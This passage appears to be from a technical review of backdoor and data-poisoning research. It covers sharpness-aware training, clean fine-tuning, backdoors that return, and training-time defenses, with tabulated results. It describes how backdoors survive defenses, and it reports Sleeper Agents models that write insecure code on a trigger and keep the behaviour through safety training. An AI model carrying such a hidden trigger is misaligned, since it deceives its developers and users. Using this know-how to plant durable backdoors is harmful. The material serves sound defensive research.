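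A common correction lets each weight move in proportion to its size, which gives the same sharpness for both settings of a and b. Even the corrected measure can mislead. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) trained one CIFAR-10 network with ordinary SGD and another with a method designed to find flat minima. The ordinary network had lower corrected sharpness (0.170 against 0.195) but a larger gap between test and training loss (0.273 against 0.205).

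### How sharpness-aware minimization works

The flatness-seeking method was sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM. It takes two steps for each batch:

1. Find the gradient g at the current weights, and move a distance ρ uphill: ε = ρ × g / ‖g‖.
2. Find the gradient at w + ε, and apply it to the original weights: new w = w − learning rate × gradient at (w + ε).

In one example, a single weight is near the bottom of a valley with loss ½aw². The weight is 0.001, ρ is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01.

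| Valley | Gradient at 0.001 | Gradient at 0.101 | Weight after an ordinary update | Weight after a SAM update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (a = 100) | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Flat (a = 1) | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.00099 | −0.00001 |

Ordinary SGD settles in either valley. SAM stays near the bottom of the flat valley but overshoots the bottom of the sharp one by 0.1. If the sharp valley is narrower than that, the weight leaves it.

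Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights at which the training loss stays low under small changes to the weights. If the training set contains poisoned examples, the loss includes them, so SAM favors weights at which both the backdoor and the real task survive such changes. If all the data are clean, no term in the loss favors keeping an existing backdoor.

### Are backdoored networks sharper?

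In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) tracked sharpness, measured by λ_max, while training one clean network and four backdoored ones on CIFAR-10. After about 100 epochs, the backdoored networks were clearly sharper. They attribute this to a backdoored network having to fit two different kinds of data.

They also offer a theorem, but it is weaker support because it only gives backdoored networks a higher upper bound on curvature. A network can have a higher bound without having higher curvature at the minimum it reaches.

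*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found more mixed results when comparing attacks. The study poisoned 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and estimated the Hessian from 1,024 images, separately for clean and poisoned data. Most of the backdoored networks were fairly flat on clean images. The main exception was the network trained with WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. Its λ_max was 176.2, so by the formula above, moving its weights a distance of 0.05 in the worst direction would raise its loss by about 0.22.

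On poisoned images, the sharpness of the loss depended on the trigger. Several attacks that add the same pattern to every image produced a loss even flatter than on clean images, while attacks that vary the trigger from image to image could produce a very sharp one. The BadNets patch was an exception, because it is the same on every image but produced a very sharp loss. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch strongly activates one path through the network. All these networks had backdoors, so the measurements don't show how a backdoored network differs from a clean one.

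The researchers also measured networks after four defenses and found that most became sharper. But they warn that the Hessian on poisoned images is meaningless for a defended network. Such a network is no longer at a minimum of the poisoned loss, so a small change to the weights can affect that loss through its slope as well as its curvature.

Tan and colleagues compared a clean network with a backdoored one of equal clean accuracy, trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. The backdoored network was about 1.7 times as sharp by the corrected measure. It scored about 16 times as high on their own measure, directional sharpness, which they compute by running a few SAM updates on small batches and recording how much the sharpness fluctuates. Averaging over the whole dataset can hide sharpness because gradients from different images cancel. Small batches reduce this problem.

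However, a network can score high without having a backdoor. Networks trained on wrong labels or misleading color cues also scored far above their clean counterparts. In the earlier comparison, the SGD network scored five times as high as the SAM network, though neither had a backdoor.

Results differ for other models. *CLIBE* (2024) found that backdoored language models were flatter than clean ones, but it measured flatness after perturbing the models' weights as part of a detection method. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found that, in logistic regression on handwritten digits, poisoning barely raised the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights but clearly raised it with respect to the input.

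The formulas for two-class logistic regression suggest why. Curvature with respect to the weights depends on the size of the inputs, which a small trigger hardly changes. Curvature with respect to the input depends on the squared size of the weights, and Cinà and colleagues saw large new weights appear at the trigger's position. An attacker who can edit the weights directly has even more freedom. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* cites handcrafted backdoors with Hessian eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller.

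### Training with SAM on poisoned data

If backdoors usually sat in sharp minima, SAM might stop a network from learning them. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses SAM to try to strengthen the backdoor, so that poisoned images are easier to find. Many detection methods first train a network on the suspect data and then look for images that the network processes unusually, and these methods often fail when the backdoor is weak.

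The table shows how SAM changed the results of five detection methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, averaged over ten attacks at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Detection method | Change in share of poisoned images found | Change in share of clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre | +29.8 points | −1.8 points |
| SCAn | +3.2 points | 0 |
| Spectral Signatures | +24.2 points | −1.3 points |
| Activation Clustering | +29.2 points | +4.0 points |
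| Beatrix | +85.5 points | −2.3 points |

The average gain in poisoned images found is 34.4 points, but only 21.6 without Beatrix. SAM also made some results worse. When Activation Clustering searched for images with the BadNets patch, it wrongly flagged 13.3% of clean images, up from 0.1%. At that rate, it flags more than twice as many clean images as poisoned ones.

The full method also rescales the network's internal features, but SAM accounted for most of the gain when the researchers tested the two separately. Against an overlay attack, Spectral Signatures found 32.9% of poisoned images when neither was used, 60.4% with rescaling alone, 90.6% with SAM alone and 94.6% with both.

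Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAM strengthens the backdoor. They measured how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger appears. SAM increased this change in the neurons that already responded most, and it also increased those neurons' weights. One would expect this if the backdoor has to survive small shifts in the weights. If the prediction changes only when the response to the trigger reaches 1, and SAM's weight shifts can lower that response by 0.1, training will favor a response of at least 1.1.

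A stronger response to the trigger does not necessarily mean that the network learns the backdoor faster. The researchers report an average attack success rate of 31.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, too low for a complete backdoor, but do not compare it with the rate for training without SAM. Neuron responses also have the same scaling problem as sharpness. Doubling a neuron's output and halving its outgoing weights doubles its response to the trigger without changing any prediction. The gains in detection are better evidence that SAM separates poisoned images from clean ones, but they do not show that SAM reduces the number of poisoned images an attacker needs.

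He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, compared attack success with and without SAM. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after an attacker faintly altered 1% of the training images. They tested a backdoor attack, Sleeper Agent, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels and do not contain the trigger, and a targeted attack, Witches' Brew, which uses no trigger.

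| Training | Backdoor success | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.8% | 73.1% |
| Adam | 92.3% | 80.2% |
| SGD with cutout | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| SAM | 79.9% | 74.3% |
| SGD with mixup | 69.7% | 58.4% |

SAM lowered the success rate of this backdoor by 12 points, about half as much as mixup did, and barely affected the targeted attack. Part of the drop may come from a mismatch between the victim's network and the one the attacker used to design the changes. Switching to Adam did not cause a similar drop, so a change of optimizer alone does not explain it. An attack designed to tolerate small shifts in the weights still succeeded 85.3% of the time under SAM.

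These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who mostly tested attacks in which the network trains on images that contain the trigger. SAM can strengthen the network's response to those images. Under Sleeper Agent, none of the training images contain the trigger. The backdoor instead depends on the faint changes pushing the weights in a particular direction, and SAM may disrupt this. He and colleagues tested only one poisoning rate, so their result shows that the network learned the backdoor less well at that rate, but not how many more poisoned images the attacker would have needed.

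### Removing a backdoor with SAM

SAM has a much clearer effect when a developer uses it to fine-tune an already backdoored network on clean data. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) call this method FT-SAM in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They explain that ordinary fine-tuning often fails because a backdoored network already fits clean images well, so its gradients on them are tiny and the weights hardly move.

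They also noticed that the neurons most responsive to the trigger tend to have large weights. FT-SAM therefore uses the version of SAM that scales each weight's shift by its size:

shift in weight i = ρ × wᵢ² × gᵢ / √(Σⱼ (wⱼgⱼ)²)

For the same gradient, a weight ten times as large moves 100 times as far in the uphill step. The gradient at the shifted weights is then much larger, especially for neurons tied to the backdoor, and repeated updates shrink these neurons' weights. Ordinary fine-tuning left them almost unchanged.

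The researchers fine-tuned backdoored networks on 5% of the clean training data, with and without SAM, using a learning rate of 0.01 in both cases. The results cover ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet.

| Average result | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attack success | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
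| Tiny ImageNet, attack success | 89.6% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy | 56.4% | 55.8% | 52.2% |

FT-SAM still kept success below 5% for all ten attacks on CIFAR-10 when only 1% of the clean data, or 500 images, was available.

The apparent gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from two attacks with correct labels, which had lowered accuracy to about 85% before fine-tuning restored it. Across the other eight attacks, FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. Karim and colleagues tested FT-SAM against 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 and found a larger drop of 4.5 points, while attack success fell by 94.3 points.

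Karim and colleagues' own method penalizes curvature more directly. It adds the trace of the Fisher information matrix to the loss on clean data. This trace is easy to compute and serves as a proxy for the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A second penalty discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images. Together, the two penalties lowered attack success by 95.9 points and clean accuracy by 2.3, but the smaller loss of accuracy may be partly due to the second penalty rather than to flatness.

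### Do flat backdoors last longer?

An attacker who controls training can also seek flatness. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, found that a backdoor in a flat region of the loss survives later fine-tuning better. They combined flatness with other measures against forgetting, so the result does not show how much flatness contributes by itself.

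The measurements of Wu and colleagues provide a rough check for backdoors that nobody deliberately made flat. Zhu and colleagues used the same type of network and the attack settings from *BackdoorBench*, so the next table compares the sharpness of seven backdoors on poisoned images with their success after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Attack | Loss on poisoned images | Success after ordinary fine-tuning |
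|---|---|---|
| LF (low-frequency pattern) | Flat | 93.9% |
| TrojanNN (patch designed to excite chosen neurons) | Flat | 35.5% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | Flat | 5.7% |
| SSBA (hidden pattern that varies by image) | Sharp | 90.0% |
| Input-Aware (visible pattern that varies by image) | Sharp | 65.9% |
| BadNets (fixed patch) | Sharp | 1.7% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | Sharp | 1.3% |

The flat backdoors averaged 45% and the sharp ones 40%, with large differences within each group. Seven attacks are too few to rule out a relationship, and the two studies may not have used the same trained networks. But the sharpness of an ordinary backdoor on poisoned images seems to be a poor predictor of how well it survives.

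### Flatness or larger steps?

Flat minima are not consistently safer on any of the three questions. Backdoored networks are often sharper than clean ones, but not reliably enough for flatness to show that a network is safe. SAM weakened one backdoor during training and appeared to strengthen the response to others. For removal, flattening the loss on clean data helps the defender, but flattening a loss that includes poisoned data can help the attacker.

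Even the success of FT-SAM may owe little to flatness. Zhu and colleagues explain it by changes in weights and gradients rather than by measured sharpness. Step sizes with and without SAM can also differ at the same learning rate. In the sharp valley of the one-weight example, the SAM update moved the weight about 100 times as far as the ordinary update did.

Learning rate and flatness are also linked in ordinary training. In a valley with curvature a, each plain SGD update multiplies a weight's distance from the bottom by (1 − learning rate × a), so the weight can settle only if the learning rate times a is less than 2. The curvature must therefore be below 200 at a learning rate of 0.01, and below 20 at a rate of 0.1. A developer who raises the learning rate may also end up with a flatter minimum.

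No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied flatness at a fixed learning rate and counted the poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor. The recent work by Tan and colleagues and the recent work on logistic regression both measure finished models instead. A simpler explanation than flatness for why SAM removes backdoors is that it moves the weights far enough to disrupt them, which ordinary fine-tuning might also do at a higher learning rate.

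## How much clean training removes a trigger, and at what learning rate?

A developer who suspects a backdoor can continue training the network on data known to be clean. A few hundred updates sometimes remove the backdoor, but in other cases it still works almost every time. A higher learning rate often helps remove it, up to the point where accuracy on clean inputs suffers. The result also depends on how much poisoned data the attacker used, how much clean data the developer has, and whether that clean data involves the trigger or the attacker's chosen behavior.

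### Why clean examples can leave a trigger alone

Suppose one unit in a network detects the trigger, and a weight of 1 connects it to the score for the target class. For a single training image, the gradient on that weight is

(predicted probability of the target class − correct value) × activity of the detector

The correct probability for the target class is 1 for images of that class and 0 for all others. For a clean image of another class, the network might give the target class a probability of 2%. The detector's activity might be 0.05, compared with 1 when the trigger is present. The gradient is then only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The table shows roughly how many updates would halve the weight if the gradient stayed constant.

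| Training image | Gradient | Updates at a learning rate of 0.01 | Updates at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, detector activity 0.05 | 0.001 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Clean but partly similar to the trigger, activity 0.5 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Contains the trigger, with its correct label | 1 | 50 | 5 |

Fine-tuning on a small clean dataset often lasts only a few hundred updates. In this example, so few updates would barely change the weight unless the steps were large or the data activated the detector.

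Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) report good evidence for this account in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. They pretrained BERT, a language model, so that certain rare symbols forced its internal summary of a text to a fixed value. After fine-tuning on clean text for three classification tasks, the triggers still worked more than 90% of the time. Triggers that occurred in the fine-tuning text worked much less often, with an average success rate below 20% on a spam-detection task. Success rose as the triggers became less similar to the words in that text.

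In image networks, augmentation can produce a similar overlap. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, a baseline of ordinary fine-tuning on 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training data cut the success rate of a corner patch from 100% to 17.2%. The researchers suggest that random cropping helped by adding black borders that may resemble the patch. When they put a full-strength patch in the center of the image, where the borders don't reach, it still worked 90.8% of the time after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning did remove fainter patches from the center, so the borders cannot be the whole explanation.

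### Early successes

The first results, from Truong and colleagues in 2020, were encouraging. They retrained their backdoored networks on separate clean sets of roughly 650 flower photographs or 7,600 CIFAR-10 images. The next table gives the success rates of their black-square trigger.

| Network | Flowers, before | Flowers, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75% | 8% | 74% | 4% |
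| NasNet | 65% | 18% | 74% | 9% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 5% | 67% | 5% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by at most two points. Retraining was less reliable against clearly visible patterns that covered the whole image.

In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion weights, to misclassify texts containing a trigger word. About 500 updates on ordinary text, compared with the 400,000 used to pretrain such a model, removed the backdoor regardless of how long the attacker had trained the model to respond to the trigger.

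Attack success after clean training depended on the text, though, falling from 97% to 6% with a collection of books and to 13% with web pages, but only to 37% with Wikipedia articles. Accuracy on the classification task also fell, from 93% to between 73% and 87%. It had been 83% before the attack. Clean training therefore seems to have undone much of the attacker's fine-tuning, including the part that had improved accuracy. The attacker had also penalized changes from the original weights, so there may have been little to undo. A backdoor learned during pretraining could be harder to remove.

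### Raising the learning rate

When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored BERT at higher learning rates, attack success fell significantly on all three tasks. They warn that high rates may also reduce clean accuracy. The effect was weaker in VGGNet, an image network. On a traffic-sign task, the highest rates brought attack success to zero only because the network failed to learn the task.

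Higher learning rates for honest clients also made most backdoors fade sooner in Lachnit and Karame's federated learning experiments, but those clients trained for thousands of rounds, far longer than most fine-tuning.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tried clean training at learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on ResNet-18 networks with CIFAR-10 backdoors. When the attacker had poisoned little of the training data, even the highest rate usually failed to remove the backdoor. It helped slightly against a faint overlay trigger, but lowered clean accuracy unacceptably.

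No single learning rate is enough to remove backdoors in general. The same rate also has different effects under different optimizers. For example, Zhang and colleagues' standard rate was 0.00002 for BERT with Adam and 0.001 for VGGNet with SGD.

### Mixup and cutout during fine-tuning

Developers can also augment the clean images during fine-tuning. An appendix to *Neural Attention Distillation* tests mixup and cutout with a box the size of a small patch. The table compares both with the paper's ordinary fine-tuning, which already included crops, flips and a larger cutout box. The tests used traffic-sign images for the reflection attack and CIFAR-10 for the others.

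| Attack | Success before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mixup | Small cutout box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 17.2% | 68.2% | 28.2% |
| Trojan patch | 100% | 71.8% | 96.2% | 50.2% |
| Blended noise | 100% | 36.6% | 99.1% | 15.3% |
| Patch with correct labels | 99.2% | 75.1% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| Faint stripes | 99.9% | 9.2% | 52.1% | 100% |
| Reflection | 95.2% | 14.4% | 8.8% | 91.9% |

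Attack success averaged 69.7% after mixup and 59.8% after small-box cutout, both worse than the 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixup also had the lowest clean accuracy, at 77.9%, compared with 80.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The paper's explanation is that augmentation removes triggers that resemble the changes it makes to images. This fits mixup's success against reflection triggers, since both blend one image into another, but it does not explain why cutout, which masks only a small box, worked so well against noise covering the whole image.

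### Backdoors planted with little poison

Fine-tuning is much less reliable when the attacker has poisoned few images. Min and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, retraining only the last layer cut attack success below 5% for all four attacks they tested. At 1%, the results were very different:

| Attack | Success before | Retrain last layer only | Retrain whole network | Replace last layer and retrain the rest |
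|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 3.2% |
| Faint overlay | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 8.5% |
| Hidden pattern that varies by image | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% | 5.6% |
| Patch with correct labels | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% | 65.0% |

Zhu and colleagues removed a fixed-patch trigger with ordinary fine-tuning, but their attacker poisoned 10% of the images and they had more clean data.

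The researchers attribute the difference to the network's features, the internal values its last layer uses to choose a class. In their plots of these features for the overlay attack, triggered images formed their own cluster at a 10% poisoning rate but were mixed in with clean images of the target class at 1%.

In the second case, the backdoor has two steps. The trigger produces features of the target class, and the last layer turns those features into the target label. Clean images seldom activate the first step, so training on them hardly changes it, and clean images of the target class reinforce the second. But when triggered images have their own cluster, no clean image depends on the link from that cluster to the target label, so fine-tuning can change the link without reducing accuracy on clean images.

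The plots cover only one attack and compress many dimensions into two, but the last column of the table supports the explanation. For that column, the researchers replaced the last layer with random weights and held them fixed, which forced the features to change. Across the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the attacks then succeeded 15.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 91.8% instead of 92.6%.

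Their final method, feature shift tuning, lets the new last layer learn too, but pushes it away from the old one by minimizing

loss on clean images + α × (new last-layer weights · original last-layer weights)

The dot product is large when the two sets of weights point the same way. The method also fixes the overall size of the new weights, so they cannot keep growing to make the dot product more negative. In 19 CIFAR-10 tests with poisoning rates of 0.3% to 5%, feature shift tuning cut average attack success from 87.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. A simplified version of SAM fine-tuning left attack success at 22.1%.

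Ordinary fine-tuning can work even when the poisoning rate is low. Truong and colleagues poisoned about 1% of their CIFAR-10 training images, and clean retraining still worked. They had more than seven times as many clean images, used networks pretrained on ImageNet, and started with weaker backdoors. The amount of clean data could explain much of the difference. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, increasing the clean data from 5% to 20% of the training set reduced average attack success after fine-tuning from 37% to roughly 10%.

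### Backdoors that return

A low attack success rate does not prove that a network has lost everything it learned about the trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took networks that five defenses had apparently cleaned and trained each one for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. They used less than 1% as many poisoned images as the attacker had, which is fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 network with a 5% poisoning rate.

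The backdoor quickly returned after every defense. Average attack success rose by about 85 percentage points in networks cleaned with feature shift tuning. A network that never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same training, so the cleaned networks must have retained something that made relearning easier.

Fine-tuning backdoored networks on correctly labeled images that contained the real trigger did have a lasting effect. After the same retraining with poison, average attack success was only 2% to 3% in four CIFAR-10 setups. This treatment requires the developer to know the trigger, which is usually not the case. It also may not always work so well. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, similar training left a patch attack that used correctly labeled poisoned images with a 25.2% success rate, even before any attempt to restore the backdoor.

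To find out why most cleaned networks relapse, Min and colleagues mixed their weights with those of the original backdoored network:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × cleaned weights

With the five ordinary defenses, attack success passed 20% once backdoored weights made up a little more than half of the mixture. After training on correctly labeled triggers, attack success was still at or below 2% at that proportion, and the backdoor returned only when backdoored weights made up more than 80%. The ordinary defenses had apparently moved the weights just far enough to disable the backdoor, so a little poisoned training could move them back.

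The researchers then designed a method to move the weights further. It computes each gradient after shifting the weights part of the way back toward the backdoored network, so the network must also resist the trigger at those shifted weights. It uses reconstructed triggers instead of the real one. On ResNet-18 with 5% poison, average attack success after retraining with poison was 4.6%, and clean accuracy before that retraining was 92.7%, down from 94.6%. One of the five ordinary defenses used the same kind of reconstructed triggers without the shift, and its backdoors returned. This supports the idea that the distance the weights move matters as well as the data.

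### Further training of language models

Some backdoors in language models fade slowly under clean training, while others disappear. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly. Near the end of the original pretraining schedule, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, so increasing the updates from 100 to 1,000 would reduce it only about as much as increasing them from 10 to 100.

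The way the researchers had mixed poisoned and clean texts also affected the decline in attack success. They compared three mixtures, all of which had brought success close to 100%. With one mixture, success fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 updates, so a measurement soon after poisoning may not predict which backdoor will last longer. The researchers draw no conclusion about the cause because they compared only three mixtures.

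Training on 100,000 harmless examples nearly erased the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, regardless of how many poisoned examples came first. In batches of 32, that is about 3,100 updates, similar to the longer Pythia runs. The number of updates alone therefore cannot explain why the Pythia backdoor lasted and the Llama one did not, but the models, behaviors and training settings all differed.

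Examples that directly counter the attacker's behavior work much faster. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German after the trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly reduced attack success, and at least 100 brought it below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia models, 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero.

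This training discourages German answers in general, so it can suppress the backdoor without involving the trigger. It may therefore leave some of the learned association in place, as ordinary defenses did in image networks. The researchers did not report whether a few more poisoned examples would restore the backdoor. To use this method, a developer would also need to know which behavior to counter.

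Safety training does not always remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models, including one that made them write insecure code. As Souly and colleagues describe the results, the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked best against them, particularly in smaller models.

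Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, so their results do not show how long a backdoor learned from web data would last. The pretraining experiments described earlier, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, are closer to that case but had mixed results.

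## What do deliberate defenses add, and what does protection cost?

Removing a backdoor after training requires data that the developer knows is clean, and many developers have none. Some defenses instead change the training run so that a network can learn from a poisoned dataset without keeping the backdoor. In their designers' tests, these defenses usually cut the attack success rate to a few percent and slightly reduce accuracy on clean data. Each relies on an assumption about how networks learn triggers, and an attack that violates the assumption can succeed almost as often as it would without the defense.

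### Unlearning what the network learns first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, used the finding mentioned earlier that the loss on poisoned images usually falls fastest. In six of the nine attacks they examined, it was almost zero after two epochs. Their method has four steps on CIFAR-10:

1. Train for 20 epochs while holding each image's loss near 0.5. If the loss drops below 0.5, reverse the update to push it back up.
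2. Isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. Train on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy.
4. Train for 20 more epochs, minimizing the average loss on the other images minus the average loss on the isolated ones.

A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of about 61%. Step 1 keeps the loss on clean images near that level, while the loss on poisoned images falls fast enough to end up below it. With a patch trigger, all 500 isolated images were poisoned, compared with 26% without the reversed updates.

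At a 10% poisoning rate, discarding those 500 images and retraining would not help, because 4,500 poisoned images would remain. Unlearning works better because step 4 averages the isolated images separately from the rest. The isolated images together have a weight of −1, while the remaining poisoned images make up only 9% of the other average, so the push against the trigger is about 11 times as strong as the push toward it. At a 70% poisoning rate, it would be only 1.4 times as strong, and an overlay attack still succeeded 62.3% of the time at that rate.

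The method fails when the network learns the trigger slowly. Wu and colleagues tested it on poisoned images with correct labels. At a poisoning rate of 5%, none of the 500 images it isolated was poisoned, so the network unlearned 500 ordinary images and kept the backdoor. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned.

Li and colleagues also found that the loss on images with a small patch can fall more slowly than the loss on clean images, probably because random crops disrupt the patch. The network still learned the backdoor. Ordinary augmentation can therefore hide poisoned images from a defense that identifies them by how quickly their loss falls. They used augmentation only in step 3, after isolating the suspect images.

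### Learning features before labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, keep the labels out of the first stage of training. A network that never sees the false label "truck" on a patched deer should represent the image as a deer. The procedure has three stages:

1. Remove all labels and train the network's feature layers with SimCLR, the self-supervised method that tells images apart.
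2. Freeze those layers and train a classifier on top of them with all the labels, using a loss designed for noisy labels. Trust the half of the images with the lowest loss.
3. Fine-tune the whole network, using labels only for the trusted half and letting the network guess the rest. Choose the trusted half again after every epoch.

Anti-Backdoor Learning treats a low loss as a sign that an image may be poisoned, whereas decoupled training treats it as a sign that the image is clean. Both can work because the first method measures loss with a network that has learned the trigger, so poisoned images are easy to fit. The network in decoupled training has not learned the trigger, so a picture of a deer with the trigger patch and the label "truck" gets a high loss, as any mislabeled image would.

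Of 2,500 patched images in CIFAR-10, only 8 ended up among the 25,000 trusted images. Attack success fell from 100% to 1.0% and clean accuracy from 94.9% to 92.4%. Learning the features with labels instead left attack success above 98% for all four attacks tested, so the label-free first stage is essential.

Correctly labeled poison is a harder case because there is no false label to detect. The method worked against Turner and colleagues' attack in these tests, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the attack's altered images look to a network like they belong to another class. A gentler alteration should make the poison harder to filter out, and a later test described below is consistent with this.

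The first stage can also go wrong, because self-supervised networks can learn backdoors from unlabeled images, as Tejankar and colleagues found.

Huang and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who had the entire clean dataset and could change every pixel. This attacker designed a trigger to make poisoned images cluster together even without labels. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against ordinary training and 1.0% of the time against the defense. The attacker had optimized the trigger on one trained network, and the researchers think the trigger lost its effect when the defender trained another from a new random start. An attacker who optimized over many networks might do better.

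### Sacrificing one network to protect another

Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, train two networks. The Victim first trains on everything for one epoch. It then trains only on the images about which it is most confident, measured by the entropy of its predictions:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the predicted probability of each class, and low entropy means high confidence. Poisoned images tend to have low entropy early in training, so the Victim learns mainly to recognize the trigger.

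The Beneficiary, the network the developer will use, trains on the remaining images for 100 epochs. It then trains for another 100 on all the images, replacing the labels of suspicious ones with its own guesses. The program subtracts the Victim's predictions from the labels, so a "truck" label counts for only 0.1 if the Victim gives "truck" a probability of 90%.

Some poisoned images always get past the Victim, so the researchers designed an augmentation called AttentionMix to weaken their effect. AttentionMix finds the region of an image where a network's internal activity is strongest, which in a poisoned image is often the trigger, and blends it with the same region of another image. Blending makes the trigger fainter, whereas CutMix can paste it intact.

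Much of the protection comes from the augmentation. Against a trigger that slightly warps the image, filtering alone left attack success at 91.0%. Adding AttentionMix reduced it to 25.2%, and the full method reduced it to 0.5%. Against a simple patch, CutMix did about as well as AttentionMix. AttentionMix appears much better against two subtler attacks, but the paper prints the same CutMix results for both attacks, and the same mixup results for both. This looks like a copying error, so the size of AttentionMix's advantage there is uncertain.

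The method shares Anti-Backdoor Learning's assumption that networks learn triggers early, and the main experiments include no attacker who tries to violate it.

### The same attacks, side by side

Zhu and colleagues also ran the two other defenses on CIFAR-10, with these attack success rates:

| Attack | No defense | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Decoupled training | Victim and Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
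| Patch | 100% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Overlay | 99.8% | 31.5% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Trigger that varies by image | 95.2% | 94.2% | 17.6% | 1.1% |
| Slight warping | 95.8% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Faint stripes, correct labels | 64.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Patch, correct labels, images altered by up to 16 levels | 96.9% | 0.5% | 91.1% | 1.0% |
| Patch, correct labels, images altered by up to 32 levels | 94.7% | 2.7% | 14.9% | 0.6% |

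Clean accuracy averaged 94.7% with no defense, 87.3% with Anti-Backdoor Learning, 91.3% with decoupled training and 94.1% with the new method.

Decoupled training failed against the gentler alteration and mostly worked against the stronger one, which is consistent with its assumption. But Huang and colleagues had measured attack success below 0.5% at both strengths. They poisoned at most 2.5% of the dataset, while the reported rate in the later test was 10%. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the results in the last column may be too favorable.

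*BackdoorBench* is a much broader study, although its lead author also co-wrote the paper on decoupled training. Wu and colleagues tested 16 defenses against 12 attacks, using four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates. At a 5% poisoning rate on a variant of ResNet-18, most defenses weakened the backdoor without greatly reducing clean accuracy. Most did noticeably worse on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the four datasets. A simple overlay remained one of the hardest attacks to stop.

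As the poisoning rate rose, decoupled training generally became weaker because its filter missed more images, while Anti-Backdoor Learning could become stronger because the gap in loss widened. A developer who doesn't know the poisoning rate therefore can't tell which defense is better.

The benchmark's summary score needs care. For each attack and defense, it is

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

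where a rise counts as zero. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. The combined adversarial training of Gao and colleagues would score 0.91 on CIFAR-10 despite losing almost 13 points of clean accuracy, because the formula treats a point of accuracy and a point of attack success as equally valuable. Few developers would.

### What each choice costs

The next table combines new results with those from earlier sections. Each arrow goes from the result for a comparable network without the measure to the result for one with it. The first nine rows cover training choices that developers often make for other reasons, and the rest cover mainly deliberate defenses.

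| Choice | Study | Attack | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight penalty, logistic regression | Cinà and colleagues | Patch, two classes | 93% → 42% | Above 90% in both | No |
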